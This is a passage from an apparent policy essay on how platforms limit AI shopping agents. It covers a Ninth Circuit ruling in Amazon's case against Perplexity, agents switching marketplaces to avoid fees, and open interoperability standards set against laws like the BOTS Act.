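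Limits can also suppress competition that helps customers. An agent that checks 100 shops for a lower price puts pressure on all of them to charge less, and a cap on searches would reduce that pressure. The Ninth Circuit gave weight to this kind of harm, writing that an order against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). A platform would do less harm by limiting effort that doesn't benefit customers, such as sending repeated messages or pursuing tiny gains in speed.

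Agents may respond to a limit by moving to another platform. Suppose a marketplace charges sellers' agents 2% of each sale to pay for checks on their owners, and a rival charges nothing. A seller with a 5% profit margin before the fee keeps 3% on the first marketplace and 5% on the rival, so it will move if it can find as many customers there. Amazon can enforce strict rules because sellers and buyers expect to find each other on its site. A ticket seller with exclusive rights to a concert is even less likely to lose agents, because no rival can offer the same seats.

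Tomašev and colleagues recommend open technical standards that let agents work across platforms, because they worry that large companies will otherwise trap users in closed systems. The same standards would make it easier for agents to escape a platform's limits. They acknowledge part of this difficulty, citing Schelling on collective action and saying that no single participant controls how far an agent economy is separated from the ordinary one. A rule that covers every platform, such as the BOTS Act's protection for ticket limits, reduces the incentive to leave, but a legislature must decide which limits deserve protection.
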